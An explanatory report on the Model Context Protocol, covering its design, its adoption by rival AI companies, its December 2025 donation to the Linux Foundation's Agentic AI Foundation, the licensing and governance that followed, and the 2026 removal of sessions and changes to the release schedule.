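# The Model Context Protocol's transfer from Anthropic to the Agentic AI Foundation

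## What the protocol does and how rival companies came to adopt it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how AI applications connect to tools and data sources. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Within six months, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had committed to supporting it. In December 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that oversees Linux and many other shared software projects.

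A language model on its own only produces text. If a user wants it to look up an order or file a bug report, the application around the model has to send a request to another program and return the answer to the model. Before MCP, each application did this in its own way. OpenAI had function calling, in which a developer describes a function that the model may ask the application to run. Other companies had plug-ins and extensions, and a connector written for one product did not work in another. *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, an account by the Microsoft-owned code-hosting company GitHub, describes custom code that often broke with the next model update. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer, told GitHub that the earlier schemes "just didn't get much traction".

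Connecting every application to every tool separately multiplies the work, which engineers call the n×m problem. Ten applications that each connect to twenty tools need 10 × 20 = 200 connections, each with its own login procedure and its own ways of failing. If they all use one protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, which makes 10 + 20 = 30 implementations. An eleventh application then requires one more implementation instead of twenty more connections. The saving is slight at small scale. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) works through an example with three applications and three tools, where nine connections become six. The case for a standard gets stronger as the numbers of applications and tools rise, and both were rising fast by 2025.

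### Following one tool call

The *Architecture overview* in the Model Context Protocol's official documentation defines three roles. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools or data to the host. It may run on the user's own machine, like a server that reads local files, or on another company's computers, like the server for the error-tracking service Sentry. A client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to a single server, so an editor connected to both of these servers runs two clients.

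In the documentation's example, someone asks an assistant about the weather in San Francisco. The client has already sent the weather server a "tools/list" request, and the server has replied with a list of its tools. One entry, "weather_current", includes a description in ordinary English and a schema (a formal description of the inputs) that requires a location and makes the choice of units optional. The host collects these lists from every connected server and gives them to the model.

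The model reads the question, picks "weather_current" and fills in the location and the units. The host intercepts the model's request and passes it to the right client, which sends the server a "tools/call" message with the tool's name and the inputs. The server looks up the weather and returns a line of text: 68°F, partly cloudy, light winds from the west. The host adds that line to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer.

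Servers can also offer resources, such as the contents of a file, and prompts, which are reusable templates for instructing a model, but the tool call is the core of the protocol. The Model Context Protocol specification lets the model choose tools automatically and recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. It does not specify which model the host runs. Nothing in the exchange above requires an Anthropic product, so a competitor could adopt the protocol without using Claude.

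The MCP specification defines the protocol's messages and rules. Most developers use a software development kit (SDK), a code library that implements the protocol in one programming language, instead of writing those messages by hand. The specification and SDKs are open source, meaning that anyone may read, use, change and redistribute them under a public licence. Maintainers review proposed changes and decide which to accept.

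### Origin and release

MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, pitched an open protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers. The two spent the next few months building it, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), an anniversary post by two of the project's leaders. Soria Parra told GitHub that the aim was to standardise patterns that Anthropic's engineers kept reinventing. MCP caught on first inside the company. Jerome Swanwick of Anthropic recalled an early internal hackathon at which "every entry was built on MCP".

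Anthropic released MCP publicly on 25 November 2024. Its launch announcement, *Model Context Protocol*, covered the specification and SDKs, support for local servers in the Claude Desktop app, and a repository of ready-made servers for products such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Block and Apollo had already built MCP into their systems, and four makers of programming tools (Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph) were working on it. According to *MCP*, a page by the consultancy noze, Anthropic used the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification free of charge.

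On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described the first version in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* as a way for the Claude Desktop app to run additional processes on the user's computer and exchange messages with them. Anyone could implement the standard, but Anthropic's own app was the main place to use it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares AI agent protocols with those of the internet, places MCP at this stage among "single promoter standards", which one company develops and promotes.

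### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI was the first rival to adopt the protocol, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support on 26 March 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) described the news as notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. Support started in the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents. A post from OpenAI's developer account, which Willison (2025) reproduced, said the company was also working on support in its API (the interface outside developers use to access its models) and in the ChatGPT desktop app.

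OpenAI added MCP support to its API on 21 May. *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) said that developers could now connect OpenAI's models to any remote MCP server "with just a few lines of code", and listed existing servers, including ones for PayPal, Shopify and Stripe. OpenAI also joined MCP's steering committee to, in its words, "contribute to this developing standard".

Google followed OpenAI in April 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote on X that MCP was "a good protocol" and "rapidly becoming an open standard for the AI agentic era". He promised support in the Gemini models and SDK and said he looked forward to developing the protocol further with the MCP team. Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* reproduced the post in full. In May, at the I/O developer conference, Google's *Building with AI* repeated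 the commitment and said it would make it easy for developers to use a wide range of open-source tools.

That same April, Google also released Agent2Agent, its own protocol for communication between AI agents, but it stayed with MCP for connecting agents to tools. On 10 December 2025, the day after the donation, Bachman and Berenberg (2025), in *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*, called MCP "a common standard".

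Microsoft made the broadest commitment of the three. At its Build conference on 19 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced support across GitHub, Copilot Studio, Dynamics 365, Azure AI Foundry, Semantic Kernel and Windows 11. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub both joined the steering committee. They also contributed a design for a registry in which developers can look up servers, and an updated authorization specification that lets people use their existing sign-in methods to give an agent access to their data. Most MCP servers had run locally until then, according to GitHub, and proper authorization made remote servers usable inside large companies.

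All three companies made these commitments more than six months before the donation, while MCP still belonged to Anthropic, so the transfer did not lead the main rivals to adopt the protocol.

### Why a competitor would join, and why ownership then mattered

A protocol becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Economists call this a network effect, and Bucknall and colleagues find it in both internet protocols and agent protocols. In the example of ten applications and twenty tools, a new application that implements the shared protocol can reach all twenty tools at once. If it used its own protocol instead, even a better one, it would have to persuade the tools' makers to do the work a second time before it could reach any of them. OpenAI faced roughly this choice in the spring of 2025. Shopify and Stripe already had servers that OpenAI's customers could use as soon as OpenAI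 adopted the shared protocol.

The licence also required no fee or permission, and it allowed any company to copy the code and continue alone if relations with Anthropic went wrong. Adopters gave up the chance to own the standard themselves, but that probably seemed a small loss after the earlier plug-in schemes had stalled. Tina Schuchman, a Microsoft vice-president, later said, "Open protocols create bigger ecosystems than any one company can build alone." Her statement is promotional, since it comes from partner endorsements that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the July 2026 version, but it fits Microsoft's interests. Schuchman credited MCP with taking the company's Foundry platform from dozens of integrations to thousands. Anthropic gained too, since a server that a company writes for ChatGPT's users can also serve Claude's.

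The same effect makes the protocol hard to leave. Bucknall and colleagues note that implementers are free to deviate from the specification, but argue that whoever defines it still "exercises significant power over the ecosystem without any formalised authority". The right to copy the code gives less protection than it seems to, because the thousands of servers that follow the original would not automatically switch to a copy.

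The July 2026 version illustrates this power. It removed sessions, which let a server link one request to the next, and the Model Context Protocol announcement acknowledged "some migration cost", especially for developers whose code depended on session identifiers. There were good technical reasons for the change, and many developers had asked for it, but such changes create work for every company that has built on the protocol. A competitor that owned the standard could in principle time them to suit its own products, or favour features that its own models handle well. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not raise this worry in their 2025 announcements. By the time of the donation, however, GitHub was writing that the need for neutral governance "became unavoidable" once several model providers and many businesses depended on MCP. GitHub was not a neutral observer, since it had a seat on the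 steering committee, so its view is useful mainly as evidence of what a dependent company wanted.

### How much use MCP gets

When the protocol was transferred, Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 97 million SDK downloads a month and 10,000 active servers. The download figure covers the Python and TypeScript SDKs, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The server figure is a weaker measure of use, because the Agentic AI Foundation wrote of more than 10,000 "published" servers, and a developer can publish a server that nobody uses. Bucknall and colleagues cite a separate count of over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026. A sevenfold rise in two months is unlikely, so the gap probably comes mostly from a different way of counting.

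Later download figures are much higher, but they do not all count the same SDKs. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million downloads a month without naming the SDKs, and the Model Context Protocol blog reported close to half a billion for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million for the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Their count uses public package registries and covers Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby, but not Go, and it includes C# and Rust only where monthly data exist. The safest comparison is within their own chart, where monthly downloads rise nearly eightfold, from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later.

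These download counts don't measure how many people use MCP, because a registry records a download each time a computer fetches the package, and the automated systems that test and deploy software often fetch it again on every run. One busy team can account for thousands of downloads a month, while a company that keeps a local copy for all its programmers may account for very few. Someone who uses MCP through ChatGPT or Claude never downloads an SDK. For comparison, Microsoft said in May 2025 that GitHub had over 150 million developers, which is less than a quarter of the monthly downloads in November 2026.

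The closest thing to a user count comes from Anthropic, which said in July 2026 that "millions of people every day" used the roughly 950 servers in Claude's directory. That figure is imprecise and covers only one company's product. The download figures show that developers kept building on MCP after the transfer. They are weak evidence that the transfer helped, because monthly downloads grew from near zero to more than 90 million in the year before it.

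## What Anthropic handed over and what the foundation controls

Anthropic announced the donation on 9 December 2025 in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, which described the recipient, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), as "a directed fund under the Linux Foundation". Neither that announcement nor the Linux Foundation's press release included the transfer contract, so readers have to work out what changed hands from trademark registers, licence files and the project's own rules.

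### The fund and the company

A directed fund is roughly a budget with its own board. Another of the Linux Foundation's directed funds, the Confidential Computing Consortium, exists to "raise, budget and spend funds" in support of a group of technical projects, according to its membership agreement. Members pay in, and a Governing Board works under a charter that it can amend only with the Linux Foundation's approval. The AAIF also has a charter. Its membership page makes all benefits subject to that charter but does not include the text. The Consortium's agreement is a reasonable guide to the AAIF's terms, but the two may differ.

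Before the transfer, MCP was an Anthropic project. It is now "a Series of LF Projects, LLC", according to the project's governance document. LF Projects is a Linux Foundation company with an address in Dover, Delaware. Since 1996, Delaware has let a limited liability company divide itself into series with separate members, managers or assets, according to *Practice Note*, a summary by the law firm Morris Nichols. MCP therefore has its own legal division within LF Projects.

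The AAIF's board controls the shared budget, but LF Projects must approve any change to MCP's governance rules.

### Who owns the name

The trademark owner decides who may use an open protocol's name, even though anyone may copy its code. The Linux Foundation told the technology news site The Stack that it "holds the trademarks and governance", but the public registers only partly confirm this.

On 6 February 2025, Anthropic filed US applications for the words "Model Context Protocol" and for a stylised mark. A trademark directory lists the stylised mark as *MPC*, and in June 2026 its entry showed LF Projects as an owner alongside Anthropic. The directory's page *LF PROJECTS, LLC* also lists the mark among the company's 93 US trademarks.

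The records for the words themselves still name Anthropic, though most of them are older. The US trademark office registered the words on 11 November 2025, four weeks before the donation, once for software and once for services. Anthropic was still the rights holder for services in January 2026 and the owner for software in February. The services registration is on the Supplemental Register, which is mainly for descriptive names and gives weaker protection. IP Australia's *Trade mark 2574249* also listed Anthropic as owner in February. In Canada, Anthropic was still the applicant in June 2026, and the application was under examination.

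Companies can sign a trademark transfer months before they record it, so registers are often out of date. Most likely, Anthropic agreed to give up all the marks and the transfers are being recorded country by country. Still, none of these records lists LF Projects as the owner of the words "Model Context Protocol". Developers who use the protocol can probably ignore this, since the governance document already applies LF Projects' trademark policy to everyone who takes part. Ownership would matter if Anthropic and the foundation disagreed about who may call a product MCP.

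### Copyright and the change of licence

Under MCP's governance document, contributors keep the copyright in new contributions and do not have to assign it to the project. If an engineer at Google writes part of the specification, the copyright stays with the engineer or Google, not the Linux Foundation.

It is less clear who owns the copyright in code that Anthropic's staff wrote before the donation. Debian, a widely used version of Linux that keeps licence records for the software it distributes, lists "Model Context Protocol a Series of LF Projects, LLC" as copyright holder of the Ruby SDK for 2024–2025. Those dates include the period when MCP belonged to Anthropic. But a copyright notice does not transfer ownership, and the governance document covers only new contributions. The public documents therefore do not show whether Anthropic assigned its older copyright or only licensed the code.

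For most users the licence matters more than the copyright. licenses.dev's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk v1.25.1* shows that the TypeScript SDK was still under MCP's original MIT licence in late December 2025. MCP began switching to the Apache License 2.0 in January 2026, according to *MCPがApache 2.0へのライセンス移行を開始した*, which the programmer koic wrote after the change reached the Ruby SDK. Apache 2.0 now applies to new code and to the specification. The rest of the documentation uses the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which lets people reuse the text if they credit its source. Core Maintainers, who vote on proposals and steer the specification, can approve other open licences as exceptions.

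The change is incomplete because the project needs the consent of people who contributed under the old terms. Contributions from anyone who has not agreed stay under MIT. Debian's record from September 2026 lists both licences for the Ruby SDK's code, because the individual files do not state which one applies.

A company that builds on MCP keeps the freedoms it had under MIT, including the right to sell closed products. Apache 2.0 adds an express patent licence. If a Microsoft employee contributes a login method on the company's behalf, Microsoft also licenses any of its patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. A user who sues over patents in the software loses that protection. This is useful for a protocol that competitors develop together, but it does not bind patent holders who never contributed, and the older MIT code has no express patent clause. The patent licence also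 applies to "the Work", meaning the licensed material itself, so a company that uses an SDK is more clearly protected than one that writes its own implementation from the specification.

Anyone who forks the project must pass on the Apache licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they change. They must also choose another name, since the licence grants no general right to the trademarks. Contributors cannot revoke the copyright licence, so neither Anthropic nor the Linux Foundation can withdraw a version already released under it.

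### Infrastructure and technical authority

Anthropic kept a role in running the project's infrastructure. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the donation, Anthropic would continue to "maintain core infrastructure", and the Linux Foundation would provide "a neutral home and infrastructure". Under the governance document, the Lead Maintainers, who have the final say on technical decisions, administer all project infrastructure. In September 2026, Debian's record for the Ruby SDK still listed an Anthropic email address as the contact. None of these documents identifies who owns the web domain or pays for the servers, so the infrastructure is the hardest part of the transfer to check.

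The maintainers who ran MCP before the donation kept technical authority and continued to run it under the same rules. In its announcement, the project told its community that "for MCP little changes". MCP's maintainers serve as individuals, with no seats reserved for companies, whereas seats in the AAIF belong to companies.

### What membership costs and buys

The AAIF started with Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. Block released an AI agent called goose in January 2025 and then asked the Linux Foundation about a neutral home for it, the foundation told The Stack. Anthropic wanted the same for MCP, and the two companies decided one joint foundation would be stronger than two. OpenAI joined soon after with AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project.

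These three founders became platinum members along with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. The Agentic AI Foundation's membership page lists the platinum level as limited to eight companies and unavailable. The prices below are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Dues | Place in the AAIF's governing bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
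| Gold | $200,000 | Nomination rights for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Nominations to various committees |
| Associate (approved non-profit, academic and government bodies) | Free | No vote or board seat |

Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named 18 gold and 23 silver members at launch. At these prices, the platinum and gold members alone would have paid $6.4 million. The membership page does not show how the AAIF divides its money among projects, so MCP's share is unknown.

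Contributing a project to the Agentic AI Foundation does not give the contributor membership or a seat on the board, according to the foundation's guide for applicants. Anthropic has its seat because it is a platinum member, and it would keep that seat if MCP left the foundation.

### The board's powers and their limits

The Governing Board decides on strategic investments, the budget, member recruitment and which new projects to approve. The donation announcement said that projects would keep "full autonomy over their technical direction and day-to-day operations".

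In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight people. David Nalley of AWS was chair and April Kyle Nassi of Google was treasurer. OpenAI's representative, Nick Cooper, is also a Core Maintainer of MCP, while Anthropic's representative, Linzy McCartney, is its intellectual property counsel. Shopify's Zhong Wu represented the gold members. Block had no one on the list, although its platinum membership guarantees a seat. Its former head of open source, Manik Surtani, had become the foundation's chief technology officer.

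The board also appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each platinum member. Its main job is to set requirements for new projects and review applications. To join, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members (at least five of the eight) and then the board's approval. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic chaired the committee in July 2026 and Microsoft co-chaired it. The chair gives Anthropic influence over which projects join MCP in the foundation, but no extra power over MCP itself.

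The boundary between the board and the projects was less clear in the foundation's first months. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, wrote that the board was beginning to set "the governance structure for the projects under its care", which sounds broader than the promise of autonomy. He also mentioned ongoing discussions about how to divide decisions between the board and the committee. MCP's governance document is the better guide, and it gives the AAIF's board no part in technical decisions or in changes to the project's rules. The board can still influence MCP by choosing which work to fund.

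### Growth since the launch

The AAIF launched with 49 members. It had 146 by February 2026 and 305 by 22 October, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) put the launch figure at fewer than 40, but the launch list has 49 names, and adding Nalley's count of 97 new members gives the February total of 146.

The number of projects rose from three to ten over the same period. The most significant arrival for MCP was probably Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) announced the protocol's donation in June 2025, so its move to the AAIF on 17 August 2026 took place within the Linux Foundation. The move put MCP and the best-known protocol from a rival AI developer under the same board, which may make it easier for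 their maintainers to coordinate.

### Why Anthropic gave it away

Anthropic said it donated MCP to keep it open, neutral and community-driven as it became what its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, called "critical infrastructure for AI". OpenAI similarly said it donated AGENTS.md so that "no single company controls its direction". The Linux Foundation gave The Stack a more commercial reason, saying the companies "want to make a market here".

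Research on earlier donations supports the commercial explanation. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, using companies' pitches before the donations, their blog posts afterwards, a questionnaire and interviews. Osborne found that giving up sole control helps companies achieve goals such as influencing industry standards, attracting more outside contributors and lowering development costs. Individual developers inside the companies often championed the donations.

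Influence over standards is the motive that fits MCP best. Anthropic benefits more from a standard that its customers and competitors trust than from one they fear, and other members stressed this in their launch statements. Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS wrote that a neutral foundation lets developers "invest confidently", and Dane Knecht of Cloudflare praised open standards for removing "the fear of vendor lock-in". Both companies were promoting the launch, but they also sell services built on MCP and had good reason to want these assurances. Anthropic's main rivals had adopted the protocol months earlier, so Anthropic was probably trying to protect MCP's position as the standard more than to win it.

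The evidence on outside contributors is mixed. Bloomberg promised to help extend the specification, and Nalley said the move to the AAIF made MCP Apps possible. Anthropic and OpenAI developed this extension together, and it lets tools display interactive forms and dashboards inside a conversation. But MCP Apps launched on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the donation, and OpenAI had been on MCP's steering committee since May 2025. The two companies could probably have built it without the foundation.

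There is little sign that Anthropic wanted to save money. It promised to keep investing in MCP and took on membership dues, although the AAIF took over the MCP Dev Summit conferences from another member, Obot.ai. Osborne's finding about individual champions fits Block more clearly than Anthropic, because the AAIF now describes Surtani as its co-founder. The public accounts do not identify who at Anthropic proposed giving MCP away.

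Anthropic made a second donation to the AAIF in October 2026, giving it Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions and scripts that agents can load when needed. In the announcement, Agentic AI Foundation (2026) quoted Soria Parra praising the foundation's "important work" in giving MCP a neutral home. Such praise is routine in a press release, but the second donation suggests that Anthropic was satisfied with the first transfer. The second handover was still at an early stage later that month, when Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* linked to the Agent Skills source code in Anthropic's own GitHub account.

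## How a change gets into the specification

The Agentic AI Foundation's board has no vote on MCP's technical content, so changes to the protocol go through the project's own procedure. A major change requires a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that describes the change and argues for it. The maintainers introduced SEPs in July 2025, five months before the donation. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), they took the idea from similar written proposals in the Python and Rust programming language communities.

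Originally, an author posted a proposal as an issue (a discussion thread on GitHub) and worked with a maintainer who sponsored it. The Core Maintainers and Lead Maintainers met every two weeks to review proposals and published their notes. On 28 November 2025, eleven days before the donation, the project replaced issues with pull requests, which are proposed edits to a project's files. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), discussion under the old system often split between two places, and it was hard to see how a proposal had changed. Cooper and Soria Parra wrote the SEP that proposed the switch, so engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic were revising the rules together before the transfer.

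The larger changes came in 2026, when the maintainers made tests compulsory and gave Working Groups control over which proposals normally get a formal review.

### From idea to release

The steps below follow Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* as they stood in late November 2026.

1. The author checks whether the idea needs a SEP. New features, incompatible changes and changes to the project's rules do, while bug fixes and clarifications need only an ordinary pull request. An idea outside the roadmap's priorities faces a longer queue and a higher bar.
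2. The author takes the idea to a group. Interest Groups define problems, and Working Groups develop solutions. The idea stalls if the Working Group can't agree on it, or if no Working Group covers the area and nobody forms one.
3. The author writes a draft, builds a working prototype and opens a pull request, whose number becomes the SEP's number. People outside the project's GitHub organisation must ask a Working Group lead or the sponsor to open it for them. A design without running code cannot win acceptance.
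4. A Working Group agrees to sponsor the SEP and names someone to act for it. If the SEP has no sponsor after 180 days, the Core Maintainers mark it dormant and close the pull request, though the author can revive it by finding a sponsor. Working Group leads can also close proposals in their area, subject to appeal.
5. The Core Maintainers review the prototype, the benefit to MCP's users, the support in the community and the fit with the roadmap. They can accept the SEP, reject it or send it back with feedback, and a Lead Maintainer can veto it.
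6. The author writes the new specification text and completes the reference implementation, a working version of the change. If the change affects how software behaves, someone must also write a conformance test, which checks whether a program follows the new rules. An accepted SEP cannot become final without that test.
7. The sponsor checks the work and marks the SEP final, and the maintainers merge it into the draft of the next version.
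8. The project publishes that version. A SEP that misses the deadline waits for a later release.

The voting rule in step 5 seems to be changing. The guidelines on the official site set no voting threshold and still describe a review meeting every two weeks. A newer text, on a second site that carries the Model Context Protocol documentation, requires a recorded seven-day vote in which more than half of all Core Maintainers must vote in favour, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against.

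In the March 2026 roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) called full Core Maintainer review of every SEP "a bottleneck" and set a goal of letting trusted Working Groups accept proposals in their own areas. Under the November guidelines, the Core Maintainers are still the only ones who can accept a proposal. Working Groups normally decide which proposals reach them, though the Core Maintainers can sponsor one themselves in exceptional cases. The process is probably harder for an outsider now, since a whole group has to agree where one willing maintainer used to be enough.

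The Core Maintainers also have a large say in what gets attention. They ranked the candidates for the March roadmap and chose four priorities: running remote servers at scale, communication between agents, the project's governance, and the needs of large companies. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) set out five for the next release and beyond: messaging for long-running agents, a single HTTP-based connection method for local and remote servers, agent identity and security, improvements to MCP's basic features, and easier SDKs. Core Maintainers share responsibility for each area with one or more Working Groups.

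### The five versions

| Version | Days since previous version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | – | First version |
| 2025-03-26 | 141 | An authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a common standard for granting access, and a new connection method for remote servers |
| 2025-06-18 | 84 | Structured tool results, and a way for servers to ask users for information |
| 2025-11-25 | 160 | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
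| 2026-07-28 | 245 | Removal of the opening handshake and sessions |

Four of the five versions came before the donation, and in that period the maintainers changed direction quickly. The March 2025 version added batching, which let a program send several messages together, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. The June version removed it 84 days later (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November 2025 version extended sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the client's model to generate text (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the next version marked the whole feature for removal.

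The longest gap came after the transfer, but the size of the July 2026 redesign explains it better than the change of owner does.

### Why sessions had to go

Suppose a company runs its weather server on three machines behind a load balancer, which sends each new request to the next machine in turn. In the 2025-11-25 version, a client had to begin with a handshake in which it and the server exchanged protocol versions and optional features. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client attached to every later request. If the session record was stored only on the first machine and the next request went to the second, the second machine could not identify the client.

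*Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) describes two workarounds. Operators could tie each client to one machine, but this could leave some machines busier than others, and the session was lost if that machine failed. Or they could keep session records in a store that all the machines shared, which gave them another system to maintain. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) notes that servers did not have to issue session IDs, but the handshake was mandatory.

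*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) says that sessions also failed at their main purpose. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open for as long as they ran. A shop that stored a customer's basket in the session would lose the basket between two calls from ChatGPT, and might share it across all of a desktop user's conversations.

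Sessions created extra traffic too. Any server might offer different tools in different sessions, so a client could not safely reuse a tool list. If an agent split a job among ten helper agents, each connected to the same five servers, the helpers had to fetch 50 lists. Without sessions, the first agent can fetch five and share them.

Alexander reported an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which 90% did not use the session ID in their own code. About 6% more contained only standard setup code. Fewer than 4% relied on sessions for other purposes, such as storing data or checking logins. Alexander expected most of these to need only routine changes, and only the 0.7% that used session IDs to route traffic to need a designed replacement. A language model classified the code, and the sample left out companies' private servers, which may depend on sessions more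 often. The survey is still good evidence that most developers would lose little from the change.

### What a request carries now

In the new version, a client can call "weather_current" without first exchanging setup messages, and any of the three machines can answer. The request includes the protocol version and the optional features the client supports, and should also identify the client software. Two HTTP headers (labels attached to a web request) give the method, "tools/call", and the tool's name, so a load balancer can direct traffic without reading the request body.

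A server can still keep a basket by creating one and returning an ID such as "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model includes whenever it adds an item. Alexander argues that this is more flexible than a session, because several agents can share one basket while each keeps its own browser. The drawback is that the model has to repeat the ID in later calls and can lose it when an application shortens a long conversation. IDs also end up in chat logs, so a server with user accounts should check on every call that the user is allowed to open that basket.

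Questions to the user also work differently. If a server needs confirmation before deleting three files, it returns the question as a result, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. This helped the database company Supabase, which already ran its MCP server without sessions and so could not easily ask such questions. Inian Parameshwaran, its head of product, told the Model Context Protocol project that Supabase's tools could now check with a user before running a query that would delete data.

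### From draft to release

Hefner and Roth's proposal, SEP-2575, removed the handshake. It is dated 18 June 2025, almost six months before the donation, and Kurtis Van Gent sponsored it. The proposal originally included commands for creating and deleting sessions, but the Core Maintainers decided to remove sessions altogether. Alexander wrote the proposal that did so, SEP-2567, in March 2026 and sponsored it himself. Under the current rules, a Working Group or the Core Maintainers as a body would have to agree to sponsor it.

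Google (2026) says that it founded the Transports Working Group, which worked on the redesign, with Hugging Face (a company that hosts open AI models) and other partners. On 19 December 2025, ten days after the donation, *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports* (Van Gent and Smith, 2025) explained why the old design had become a bottleneck for companies handling millions of requests a day. The work was already under way by then, so the foundation did not start it.

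On 21 May 2026 the maintainers locked a release candidate, a near-final version of the specification. They gave SDK maintainers and client developers about ten weeks to test it on real workloads before the final release on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Beta SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Go and C# came out about four weeks before that release.

Nothing stopped working on release day. Model Context Protocol (2026) had told developers that existing servers could stay on the old version and that new clients would fall back to the handshake when they reached one. But when an old client tried to connect to a server that supported only the new version, the server rejected its handshake and the connection ended. Four months later, *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec* (Tiwari, 2026) identified this as the failure developers were hitting in practice. Tiwari's company offers MCP server testing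 tools, so he has a commercial interest in migration problems, but the failure follows directly from the design. Developers can avoid it by supporting both versions, which the new TypeScript SDK does by default.

To adopt the new version, developers had to delete their session code and pass any stored state through explicit IDs. They also had to check that intermediate servers forwarded the new headers, and update any code that looked for the old error number for a missing resource. Anyone who had built on the experimental tasks feature had to move to a redesigned version, which Model Context Protocol (2026) lists as an official extension outside the core protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation expected modest updates for servers that only look things up, and a broader review for those that control browsers or run long workflows.

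### Twelve months' notice

Sessions were removed without a deprecation period, the time when a feature still works but developers know it is due for removal. Alexander wanted to remove them at once because clients could not safely reuse tool lists while any server might still depend on sessions. The same release introduced a policy meant to make such abrupt removals rare.

SEP-2596 sets the policy for removing features, which Model Context Protocol (2026) justifies partly by citing the sudden removal of batching. A feature is now active, deprecated or removed, and it must stay deprecated for at least twelve months before removal. The twelve months start when the project releases the version that first marks the feature as deprecated, not when the maintainers approve the decision. After that, the Core Maintainers may remove the feature from the next version without another SEP, or leave it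 in place for longer.

The July 2026 version deprecated three features under this rule: sampling, roots (which tell a server which files and folders it may use) and logging (which sends a server's diagnostic messages to the client). Their twelve months end on 28 July 2027, so the version planned for March 2027 must still include them. The first regular release that could omit them is planned for 28 September 2027.

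The maintainers can shorten the notice to ninety days if they cannot fix a feature in place and either attackers are exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory about it. The policy also allows only three months for HTTP+SSE, an old connection method, because developers had known since March 2025 that it was being phased out. The July release announcement promised a "year-long offramp" for it, but anyone still using it should not count on the longer period.

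The proposal listed three grounds for deprecating a feature: a better replacement, a risk that the maintainers cannot fix, or very low use. The standing Model Context Protocol policy also allows any other reason that the Core Maintainers consider appropriate. Companies that build on MCP therefore get time to adapt, but no assurance that a feature they depend on will be kept. Large implementers also opposed supporting old versions indefinitely, which they called "corrosive tech debt" at a maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026.

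### Two releases a year

The gaps between versions have ranged from 84 to 245 days, which makes it hard for companies to plan. On 11 November 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a release every six months, generally on the last Tuesday of March and September. Van Gent wrote up the new process as SEP-3398. In late November, the Model Context Protocol index still listed it as accepted rather than final, but the project was already using it as a guide.

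The first release to follow the regular schedule should be 2027-09-28. Counting back from that date gives these stages:

| Stage | Approximate date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Late January 2027 | Maintainers and Working Groups discuss what to work on |
| Reviews | From late March | Core Maintainers consider proposals |
| Soft freeze | Mid-July | Every included SEP must be final, and only fixes and clarifications may follow |
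| SDK betas | Mid-August | Developers can test the new version with the main SDKs |
| Hard freeze | Late August | Only critical security fixes and repairs to release-blocking defects may go in, after a full Core Maintainer vote |
| Release | 28 September | The project publishes the specification and release notes |

Planning for the September release starts while the maintainers are still finishing the March one. Three release managers coordinate the work: Delimarsky, Soria Parra and, for the next cycle, Luca Chang, who co-wrote the original tasks proposal. Under the newer guidelines, they rank proposals for review, first by how well each fits the roadmap and then by when it was ready. The role gives them no extra say over which proposals pass, although Delimarsky and Soria Parra can already vote on and veto proposals as Lead Maintainers. A proposal ranked low could still miss a release.

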